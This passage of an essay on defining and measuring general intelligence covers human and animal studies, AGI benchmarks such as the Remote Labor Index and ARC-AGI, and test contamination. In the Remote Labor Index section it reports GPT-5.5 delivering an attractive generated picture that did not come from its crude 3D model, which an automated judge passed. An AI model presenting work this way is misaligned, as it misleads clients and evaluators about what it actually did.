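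The separation between fluid and crystallized intelligence is also incomplete. *Structure and Correlates of Cognitive Aging in a Narrow Age Cohort* followed 70-year-olds for three years and found that changes in their crystallized ability, memory, processing speed and spatial ability tended to occur together. A single factor accounted for nearly half of the variation in these changes. A retired judge who seems generally intelligent to everyone who knows her may be much slower at unfamiliar puzzles than she was at 25, but she still has some fluid intelligence.

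Brain injury might impair one kind of general intelligence more than the other. For years, psychologists were puzzled that patients with frontal lobe damage could have normal IQs yet do badly on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which requires them to work out a sorting rule from feedback and notice when the examiner changes it. According to *A Meta-Analysis of Relationships between Measures of Wisconsin Card Sorting and Intelligence*, one explanation is that the IQ tests of the time measured too little fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems. On this view, the patients had kept their knowledge but lost some of this ability.

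Later evidence supports this only in part. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* found that patients with frontal lobe damage scored 0.46 standard deviations below healthy people on a test of fluid intelligence. Another team found no link between frontal damage and scores on a standard test with visual patterns. The damage also rarely affects fluid intelligence alone. The patients in *Cognitive reserve and cognitive performance of patients with focal frontal lesions* had lower fluid intelligence, but were also slower, had worse short-term memory and had more trouble naming things.

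*The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* reviews studies of patients with frontal lesions, Parkinson's disease and frontotemporal dementia, whose deficits are not fully explained by a loss of fluid intelligence. Once the researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence, the patients did as well as healthy people at card sorting but were still worse at multitasking, which requires keeping a main goal in mind while dealing with smaller ones. How much a person can do in everyday life therefore depends on more than knowledge and the ability to solve new puzzles.

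None of these studies describes anyone who kept a wide range of abilities but could no longer solve any new problem, or the reverse. They therefore provide no counterexample to Xu's claims that both conditions are necessary. They do not confirm those claims either, because studying people who all have both abilities cannot show what someone with only one would be like.

### Natural selection in the developers' place

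A problem that is new to a person may be one the species has faced for a long time, so evolutionary psychologists ask whether our ancestors met it often enough for a solution to evolve. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby distinguish *dedicated intelligence*, which solves a predefined set of problems, from *improvisational intelligence*, which comes up with solutions to new ones. Burkart and colleagues give the digging wasp as an example of behaviour at the dedicated extreme. The wasp measures a hole before placing a larva and its prey inside, and if interrupted, it has to start the whole sequence again.

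*General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Kanazawa, 2004) argues that general intelligence evolved specifically to solve evolutionarily novel problems. Kanazawa thinks our ancestors' lives on the African savanna changed so little that specialized mechanisms could handle nearly everything. The exceptions were occasional emergencies, such as lightning setting fire to the brush near a camp, a drought wiping out the usual foods, or a flash flood cutting somebody off from their group. People who could reason their way out were more likely to survive. He concludes that general intelligence began as just another specialized mechanism, and that it seems general today only because we have filled the world with new things.

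Kanazawa predicts that people with a high *g* will do better at evolutionarily novel problems but no better at familiar ones. One of his tests uses a logic puzzle in which people decide which cards to turn over to check an "if P, then Q" rule. When the rule was abstract, people who solved the puzzle had college admission test scores 83 points higher than those who failed (1,270 against 1,187). When the rule was about catching someone who breaks a social agreement, such as a minimum drinking age, the gap was 36 points in one experiment and 9 in another. He also analysed a large US survey that included a ten-word vocabulary test. Vocabulary scores correlated 0.53 with years of schooling, 0.004 with ever having married and −0.12 with number of children.

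The survey is weak evidence because, as Kanazawa acknowledges, intelligent people may not want to marry or have children. The card puzzle result is also disputed. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011) found in *General intelligence predicts reasoning ability even for evolutionarily familiar content* that *g* did predict performance when the content was familiar.

In *Evolutionary psychology and intelligence research cannot be integrated the way Kanazawa (2010) suggests*, Penke, Borsboom and colleagues (2011) reject Kanazawa's theory, arguing that he confuses a variable with a mechanism. Walking on two legs is an adaptation, and running speed varies among people who have it, but running speed also depends on the heart and on the motivation to train. Similarly, two people can have the same *g* for different reasons, and there is evidence that people who do equally well on intelligence tests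 use their brains differently. Penke and colleagues also describe an older model in which each test draws on a random sample of many small mental processes. Tests then correlate because their samples overlap, even though no single process is common to all of them.

Their other objection applies to any theory that treats novelty as a single kind of problem. Natural selection can shape a mechanism only around features that problems share, but calling a problem "novel" means only that our ancestors did not encounter it. Lightning, flash floods and television characters, for example, have no shared structure. Penke and colleagues think that simple rules of thumb, flexible development and learning from other people are more plausible evolutionary responses to novelty.

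Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, accepts that natural selection can act only on what recurs, but argues that new problems share abstract features with old ones. Every flood is different, yet in every flood some things cause others, and some objects resemble ones people have used before. Natural selection could therefore have equipped people to reason about causes, similarities and things that occur together. If Koenigshofer is right, the ability to solve unforeseen problems depends on rich priors about what those problems have in common with older ones. This is compatible with the unforeseen-problem definition, because developers can supply general principles without foreseeing a particular kind of problem.

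### General intelligence in animals

Researchers have looked for a general factor in animals by comparing individuals within a species and by comparing species. Burkart and colleagues reviewed this work, including the studies in the table.

| Animals | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 241 mice | Five learning tasks | One factor explained 38 percent of the variance |
| 60 mice | Mazes, detours and working memory | No evidence of *g*; the first factor explained 19 percent |
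| 30 rhesus macaques | Six memory and learning tasks | One factor explained 48 percent |
| 99 chimpanzees | 13 physical and social tasks | Evidence of *g*, with a heritability of about 53 percent |
| 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children | 15 physical and social tasks | No evidence of *g* in either group |
| 99 individuals from seven primate species | 17 tasks | No evidence of *g* within or between species |
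| 62 primate species | Published reports of five kinds of behaviour, including tool use and innovation | One factor explained 65 percent of the variance between species |

Burkart and colleagues conclude that the evidence favours general intelligence in mice and primates, though they want much more validation. The negative result for chimpanzees is weaker evidence against general intelligence than it seems, because the same tests also failed to find *g* in human children. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reply in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and explains nothing about how animals' minds work or evolved.

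Several findings suggest that animals that do well across many tasks also tend to handle novelty well. Mice with a high *g* on ordinary learning tasks were also better at finding efficient ways to search a complex maze and at working out what a new item meant by ruling out the alternatives. Primate species with a higher general factor innovate more in the wild, but this link is partly built into the measure, because researchers used innovation as one of the five behaviours to calculate the factor. The factor also correlates with how well the species learn in laboratory tests, which is better evidence.

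Birds with larger brains and higher rates of innovation are more successful at colonizing new regions. This fits the *cognitive buffer hypothesis* that large brains evolved because they help animals cope with unfamiliar or unpredictable surroundings. However, an animal may succeed in a new region using its old behaviour. A more direct test would be to train animals to solve a problem in one domain and see whether they can apply the solution in another. Burkart and colleagues found that nobody had yet tested whether rodents or primates with a higher *g* are better at this.

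Animals can be skilled without being general. Hyenas rival the larger monkeys and apes at social tasks, but there is no evidence that they are comparably good at anything else. It is often hard to tell whether such a skill is innate or learned, because a learned skill can become as fast and automatic as an instinct. Researchers can sometimes find out by having one species raise another's young. If the young animals behave like their foster species, they must have learned the behaviour.

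### Shared priors and bodies

The correlations between test scores in people and animals depend partly on how alike the test-takers are. People have similar brains and senses, and they share basic expectations, such as that unsupported objects fall. Most human studies test people from similar cultures, and laboratory mice grow up in almost identical cages. Burkart and colleagues argue that if individuals grew up in very different conditions and specialized in different skills, the correlations could disappear even if they all had general intelligence.

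Doing many tasks and solving unfamiliar problems could be much less correlated in machines than in people. A person with a large vocabulary had to learn every word, so the vocabulary is evidence of an ability to learn. Developers can give a machine a dictionary without giving it any ability to learn. They could also build something like Turing's child machine, which would learn well but initially know almost nothing. Fluid intelligence predicts a person's other abilities, but this correlation in people is no reason to expect that a machine that solves unfamiliar puzzles will be good at anything else.

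## Test batteries that measure how many tasks a system can do

### The grid in "Levels of AGI"

A person who does well on a few mental tests will probably do well on others. Examiners cannot assume this about a machine, so they have to test it on many different tasks to measure its range. A collection of such tests is called a battery, and its designers decide which tasks to include and how well a system must do them.

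In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rate a system's *performance* by comparing it with people, and its *generality* by the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. They call a system narrow if it does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and general if it does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance required | Example of a narrow system | General systems in 2023 |
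|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or slightly better | Early rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero | None |

Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that the paper's 2025 update still rated the best systems as emerging AGI. That rating predates the models of late 2026.

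Whether a system counts as general depends on the level of performance required. Suppose a program matches the median skilled adult at 80 out of 100 office tasks but reaches the 90th percentile at only five. It is general at level 2 but narrow at level 3.

The grid also has only two columns for generality, so a system that does 500 tasks and one that does 50,000 may share a column. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized this division. They propose five levels of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between the other two. More columns make the scale finer, but someone still has to choose the tasks.

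Morris and colleagues deliberately judge a system by what it can do and ignore how it does it. Xu objects that this overlooks how the system acquired its abilities. He fears that research will return to the pattern behind the AI effect, in which developers solve the problems and machines carry out the solutions.

The grid gives learning somewhat more weight than Xu suggests. Its general column includes learning new skills, so his collection of special programs would fail some of the tasks. But learning is only one kind of task among many, and level 2 requires competence at only *most* of them, so the collection could fail every learning task and still reach level 2. Xu concedes that adaptability eventually shows up in performance, so a long enough trial might expose a system that never learns, even if a single round of tests did not.

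### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 colleagues, measures breadth as a percentage. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and his colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities to choose ten domains worth ten points each, and adapted tests that psychologists give to people. A system needs all 100 points to count as AGI.

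| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
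| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, still listed only these two models in August 2026. There is no automatic test to run on a new model. The paper describes tasks that anyone can try on a system and grade, so two graders may give the same system different scores.

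The total also depends on the weights, as in the mathematical measures. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. If those three domains carried half the weight, its total would rise from 57 to about 68. The paper acknowledges that other weights could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* lists other choices that the underlying psychology does not settle, such as how to adapt a human test for a machine. It also says the definition is unclear about whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it.

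Learning and dealing with novelty contribute little to the total score. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the task closest to Xu's idea of adaptation, is worth one point, and both models scored zero on it. A system with full marks in eight domains but none for on-the-spot reasoning or long-term memory storage would score 80 percent. This definition of AGI requires 100 percent, but someone who saw only the total might think the system was close.

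Hendrycks and his colleagues also warn that a system with 90 percent overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a stricter rule. It groups batteries into families such as reasoning, learning and memory, and scores a system by its worst result in each family. To reach a level, the system must pass a threshold in every family, so a high score for mathematics cannot make up for a zero in memory.

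### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out a newer plan from Google DeepMind. Shane Legg, who helped devise universal intelligence, co-wrote both this paper and "Levels of AGI". The plan names ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

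Examiners first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of adults, under the same conditions, and calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms. This produces ten percentiles, one for each faculty, which are not combined into a total score. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that scores above the median in nine faculties and far below it in the tenth to fail at some tasks that most people can do.

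How well a system scores depends on which people it is compared with. "Levels of AGI" compares a system with adults who are skilled at the task, whereas the new framework uses a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. In a country where few people speak Portuguese, a program with very basic Portuguese would beat the median adult but be useless as a translator. Todd points out that employers hire specialists for most jobs, not people chosen at random.

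Burnell and colleagues agree with Morris and colleagues that a test should measure what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. They would therefore test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They acknowledge that the intelligence they attribute to a model then depends on its harness. A model could be rated more intelligent after being given better tools, even if the model itself had not changed.

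Hendrycks and his colleagues are more suspicious of such help. They describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model that cannot store new memories may reread a very long transcript every time it answers, and a model that misremembers facts may look them up. They think these workarounds create an illusion of generality and break down on work that takes days or weeks. This disagreement matters to anyone who wants to know whether an ability belongs to the model or to the people who built its harness, but not to someone who only wants to know what a product can do today.

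The framework quotes Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 book, which describes AGI as a system that can learn to solve problems it knew nothing about when its developers built it. Learning is one of the framework's ten faculties, but Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are still largely missing for it, as they are for attention, metacognition and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and at the same time launched a public contest to build the missing tests.

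### Paid work as a test

A test battery can also draw its tasks from work that people pay for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. The projects include architecture, product design, video animation, audio editing and data analysis, and span 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Some took more than 100 hours.

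Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's finished product. An AI agent gets the brief and the files. Three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects on which most evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. They use 230 of the projects for scoring and keep them private so that companies cannot train on them.

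In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. The projects it completed were cheap, worth $1,720 of a total of almost $144,000. Evaluators found that 46 percent of the agents' work was of poor quality and 36 percent was incomplete, such as an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

Mazeika and colleagues report that, around the same time, another test found AI models nearly as good as humans at tasks that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web. The two results are compatible because a freelance project combines many tasks, and one bad step can ruin it. A system can therefore look broad or narrow depending on whether the examiner counts small tasks or whole projects.

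The rate has since risen quickly. The mid-2026 figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Date | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
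| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some of the early rise came from better harnesses. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that critiqued the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5, which costs more to run. In 2025, GPT-5 had also scored higher with one harness (1.7 percent) than with another (0.8 percent), though the gap was only about two projects.

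Human judges are still important. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate matched human verdicts on four earlier systems. It then passed far too many projects from two newer models, including 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's, whereas people accepted 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver realistic pictures of it. It produced a crude, malformed 3D model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture, and a judge has to open the 3D file to notice that the picture did not come from it.

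The results also show that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. The AI agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the hours professionals needed for a project increased. Agents finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. This is a problem for the generality measure of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, which requires a scale of difficulty. These agents would seem less general on a scale based on human working hours than on one based on how hard the tasks are for them.

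### Breadth in law and in company definitions

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places special duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. It defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can form part of many different products. The definition does not list the tasks, set a minimum number or mention what the developers foresaw.

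Breadth suits this purpose because a model that does many jobs can cause harm in many places, whether or not it can learn new ones. A regulator can also check what a model does more easily than what its developers had in mind. But how software gets its abilities also matters under the Act. The preamble excludes programs that only follow rules written by people from what counts as an AI system, so the law would probably not cover the office program, even though it does a thousand jobs.

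OpenAI's charter sets a much higher standard, since its AGI must outperform people at "most economically valuable work". The Remote Labor Index is one of the closest tests of this, but even a perfect score would not show that a system meets the standard, because work only has to match a professional's to count. The index also leaves out physical labour, work in teams and jobs such as tutoring that involve talking to the client.

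Profit is a poor measure of how many tasks a system can do, because narrow technologies can also earn billions. *A Definition of AGI* gives the iPhone as an example. According to the paper, OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit.

### Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

A model that beats its rivals on one benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) often beats them on others. *A Definition of AGI* cites two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many capabilities correlate strongly with the computing power developers use in pre-training. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data.

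Anthropic compared Claude Fable 5.2 with its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on 11 benchmarks, and the newer model did better on all of them. Scores rose from 56 to 70 percent on a coding test, from 45 to 73 percent at reading charts and from 28 to 65 percent at controlling a simulated robot.

If models' scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, the models can be put on a single scale. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5. A shared factor in the scores also lets an examiner use a model's results on some benchmarks to make a reasonable guess about its results on others, and it counts against the idea that every improvement is confined to a single test.

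A strong shared factor does not show that a model has one general ability that it uses for everything. The factor can come from something as simple as speed, as in the example of the copies of the office program on faster and slower computers. Computing power could have a similar effect on AI models, because a company that can afford more of it can usually also afford more data and more engineers, who may improve the model separately in each field. The title of Ilić and Gignac's paper leaves open whether the pattern indicates general intelligence "or achievement".

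The correlation is also far from perfect. In Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5 is better than GPT-6 Astra at controlling the robot (39 percent to 30) but worse at scientific research tasks (59 to 68). Two systems with similar averages can also differ widely in the jobs they can finish. GPT-5.5 Pro scores within a point of Claude Fable 5 on Epoch AI's index, yet Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many freelance projects as GPT-5.5. That comparison is rough, because the projects were not done by the Pro version and Fable 5 had three times the budget.

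### Altered test items

Examiners can look for memorized answers by changing the questions, as two well-known studies did with earlier models. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed the rules of familiar tasks. GPT-4 was almost perfect at adding two-digit numbers in ordinary arithmetic but much worse in base 9, where 27 plus 62 is 100. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed the details of school mathematics problems but kept the rules. Models did worse when only the numbers changed. When the researchers added a sentence that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer, some models' scores fell by up to 65 percent.

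A defender of the breadth definition can reasonably reply to Xu that these failures show that some batteries overestimate breadth, not that breadth is insufficient. A model that can add in base 10 but not in base 9 has a narrower range than its score suggested. A model that fails when the numbers change could never do the task, and could only answer some of the questions used to test it. *A Definition of AGI* makes a similar distinction between solving a dataset and solving a task. To show that breadth is insufficient, a critic needs a system that can do a wide range of tasks and still lacks general intelligence.

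A score can also drop for reasons other than memorization. Burnell and colleagues note that quirks in a task's structure can raise or lower the performance of both people and machines. People find the card puzzle from the previous section much easier when it concerns a drinking age than when it uses abstract symbols, even though the logic is the same. A fair examiner would give the altered questions to people too and compare their drop in score with the machine's.

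The 2023 and 2024 results also don't show what current models can do. GPT-4 scored zero out of ten for on-the-spot reasoning in *A Definition of AGI*, and GPT-5 scored seven. The private projects in the Remote Labor Index are better evidence about the models of late 2026, because companies cannot train on projects they have never seen. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41 percent of them.

Newer batteries include protections against memorization. Burnell and colleagues call for private questions in varied formats, audited by an independent party. *A Definition of AGI* recommends rephrasing questions or replacing them with similar ones, to counter companies that train on material close to the test. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* proposes limiting how far a system's score may fall when examiners change the battery. Most such changes produce new problems of a familiar kind. A system that copes with all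 of them has passed a test of what Chollet calls local generalization, but its developers may have foreseen every kind of task in the battery.

### General ability or preparation for the test

Suppose two companies want a high score on the Remote Labor Index. One trains its system on a wide range of material and never looks at the benchmark's list of 23 project categories. The other buys thousands of old freelance projects in those categories and trains its system on them. Neither system has seen the private projects, and both complete 80 percent of them. The evaluators judge only the finished files, so they give the two systems the same score.

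The two systems are equally good for a client who needs a floor plan, but they may differ when the work changes. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of the electronic calculator, which took over the work of people who did sums for a living. Those people learned other jobs, which the calculator could not do. Mazeika and colleagues expect AI to be different, and argue that a system that automates all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have the general skills to do new jobs as they arise. Overfitting means preparing so closely for a set of tasks that the skill does not carry over to others.

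The argument depends mostly on that condition, and index scores don't show whether it holds. An examiner who knew what each company had trained its system on could begin to check, but companies rarely publish this. Examiners can instead give both systems work outside the 23 categories, such as tutoring a student or managing a team. If the first system does well and the second does not, the first had the more general ability. The comparison is most informative the first time, because once examiners add the new work to the battery, developers can prepare for it too.

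## Tests made of problems the developers have not seen

Examiners can keep a problem secret, or invent it after the developers have finished their system, so that the developers can't prepare for it. Researchers tried both methods on game-playing programs long before large language models existed.

### Games with rules that arrive at the start of play

Barney Pell proposed one of the earliest tests of this kind, called Metagame, in his 1993 doctoral thesis at the University of Cambridge. Chess programs had become very strong, but Pell objected that people had done much of the interesting analysis for them. In Metagame, a computer generates the rules of a new chess-like game. Programmers know the class of games in advance, but not which game their programs will play. Each program receives the rules and must play without human help.

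Pell's own program, Metagamer, analysed a game's rules to estimate how much each piece was worth, and used those values to choose its moves. It could play a game competitively on its first attempt, even if Pell had not known about the game in advance. But it didn't learn from experience, so by Xu's axiom it had no intelligence, even though it could solve unforeseen instances.

Researchers at Stanford University turned the idea into an annual competition, General Game Playing, which began in 2005 with a prize of $10,000. The organizers write the rules of each game in a logical language that every program can read. The programs receive the rules shortly before play starts, and then have a fixed time for each move. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007, 2008 and 2012. It simulates many complete games from the current position and favours the moves that tend to lead to wins. This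 method needs very little knowledge of any particular game, but it depends on having rules that let the program simulate the game exactly, which a warehouse robot would not have for a flood.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, also withheld the rules. In 2019 it announced SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). Some teams built agents for familiar settings, such as Monopoly or a cart that balances a pole. Other teams designed changes to those settings and kept them secret from the agent builders. Each trial starts in the normal setting, then the rules, objects or physics change without warning. Evaluators measure whether the agent notices the change, how often it raises false alarms, and how well it performs afterwards. The design resembles Langley's proposal to plot an agent's performance before and after a change. However,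 the agent builders know the original setting and that something in it will change, so they can prepare the agent to look for surprises.

ARC-AGI is the best-known series of tests of this kind for current AI models. It grew out of the paper in which Chollet proposed his formula. The table compares what developers can't see in advance under each design.

| Test | What developers know in advance | What they do not know |
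|---|---|---|
| Metagame | The class of chess-like games | The particular game |
| General Game Playing | The language that describes the rules | The particular game |
| SAIL-ON | The normal setting, and that it will change | What will change, and when |
| ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 | The puzzle format and many examples | The rule behind each hidden puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3 | The controls and 25 public games | The rules and goal of each hidden game |

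### ARC-AGI's hidden puzzles

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format that the first two versions share. Each puzzle shows two or more pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, and a rule turns the input grid in each pair into the output grid. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input, and may submit two answers. In a very easy puzzle, the rule might be to keep the largest shape and erase the rest. The grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten values.

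Every puzzle has a different rule. Solving the puzzles requires only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, simple counting and the difference between inside and outside. Children usually have this knowledge before age four. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has 400 public training puzzles, which show test-takers the format and the core knowledge they will need. Another 120 puzzles are *semi-private*. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the tests, doesn't publish them, but it has to send them to companies' servers to test commercial models, so they could leak. A further 120 are fully private, and the foundation uses them only to score its competition entries, which run offline.

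The foundation's frequent claim that people can solve 100 percent of the puzzles describes people as a group. Two people took the private test of the first version. They scored 97 and 98 percent, and between them they solved every puzzle. For the second version, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and the foundation kept only puzzles that at least two of them solved. A puzzle that eight out of ten people failed could therefore count as solvable. According to eWeek, the foundation tested more than 400 people, and their average score was 60 percent.

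Language models did poorly on the first version for years. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024, although developers had greatly increased the models' size and training data in those years. Specialized systems did better. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score on the private puzzles rose from 33 to 55.5 percent in the 2024 competition.

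In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent on the semi-private puzzles within the foundation's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He also said that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles. The semi-private test has 100 puzzles (ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024), so o3 had solved dozens of puzzles it had not seen, in a format it had been trained on.

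The version of o3 that OpenAI later released to the public scored lower. ARC Prize measured it at 41 to 53 percent on the first test, depending on how long it reasoned, and at no more than 3 percent on the second. The two versions of o3 may have differed in several ways, so the drop on the first test doesn't show how much the practice had helped. The result on the second test shows that problems in a familiar format can still be very hard if their rules are complicated enough.

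### From 24 to 91 percent on the second version

The 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 had 1,455 teams. The winning team, NVARC, solved 24.03 percent of the private puzzles for about 20 cents each. It trained its model on many artificial puzzles, and the model trained further on the example pairs of each private puzzle before answering it.

The foundation announced the 2026 results on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25 percent, and that four teams passed the 85 percent threshold for the Grand Prize. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the score is for hidden puzzles. Chen's system therefore did much better than the average person in the foundation's study.

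Large commercial models, which can use far more computing power than the competition allows, had already reached this level. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score among them in late 2025, 37.6 percent (ARC Prize, 2025), and GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 percent in July 2026.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another leading competition system, which scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an openly available language model work separately on each puzzle, writing short programs that might turn the inputs into the outputs and checking them against the examples. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder also shrank the model to fit the competition's hardware and trained one version on records of how the agents had worked. He attributes the result to many such choices rather than any single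 one.

The system's builders supplied a lot, including a model already trained on much of the internet and a procedure suited to puzzles with exact rules, but they did not supply the rule for any hidden puzzle. Under Chollet's formula, these priors would lower the system's score, but finding the rules would still count toward it.

Two smaller systems help separate the builders' contribution from that of the training data. CompressARC, which Chollet and colleagues include among the prize-winning work of 2025, has only 76,000 adjustable numbers and no training before the test. It looks for the shortest description of each puzzle's example pairs, starting from scratch each time, and solves 20 percent of the evaluation puzzles in ARC's first version. AlexNot, described in Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, has no neural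 network. Its builders gave it pattern-matchers for core knowledge and a method of searching for short programs. It scores 13.33 percent on public puzzles from the second version, for less than a hundredth of a cent each. Neither system could have memorized its answers from a large body of text, so some ARC puzzles can be solved with good general priors and a search, though both scores are far below 91 percent.

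### Signs that models know the format

Keeping the puzzles secret prevents a model from memorizing the answers, but the model can still learn what ARC puzzles are like. Chollet and colleagues think this is now a problem for the first two versions. They argue that if the public and private puzzles are similar enough, training on many public ones can overprepare a model for the private ones.

Their main evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation's software presents the grids as rows of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours. Yet the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC's own displays use for those numbers. The model is very unlikely to have guessed them, so its training data must have included ARC material, and it recognized the format from the numbers alone.

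This doesn't show that Google trained the model for the test on purpose. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, and anyone who collects text from the internet is likely to collect discussions of them. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the exposure was deliberate or accidental, or how much it raised the scores. Knowing that 3 means green doesn't help a model find a new rule, but a model could also learn from the same material which sorts of rules puzzle-writers tend to choose, and that could help.

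### ARC-AGI-3: games with no stated rules or goals

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaced the puzzles with simple video games. At each step, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of allowed actions, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. The player gets no instructions and isn't told what the shapes represent, what the actions do or what counts as winning. One of the games is a maze with guards and moving patrols, which the player has to discover by trying things.

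A system's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it uses. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 people, and the full set has 135 games. For each level, the foundation found the median number of actions used by the people who completed it. A system scores 100 percent if it completes every level in no more actions than the median for that level. If the median is 40, for example, a system that needs 200 loses most of the credit for that level, even though it finishes. Chollet's formula also penalizes a system for needing more experience, and counting actions is a practical way to measure this.

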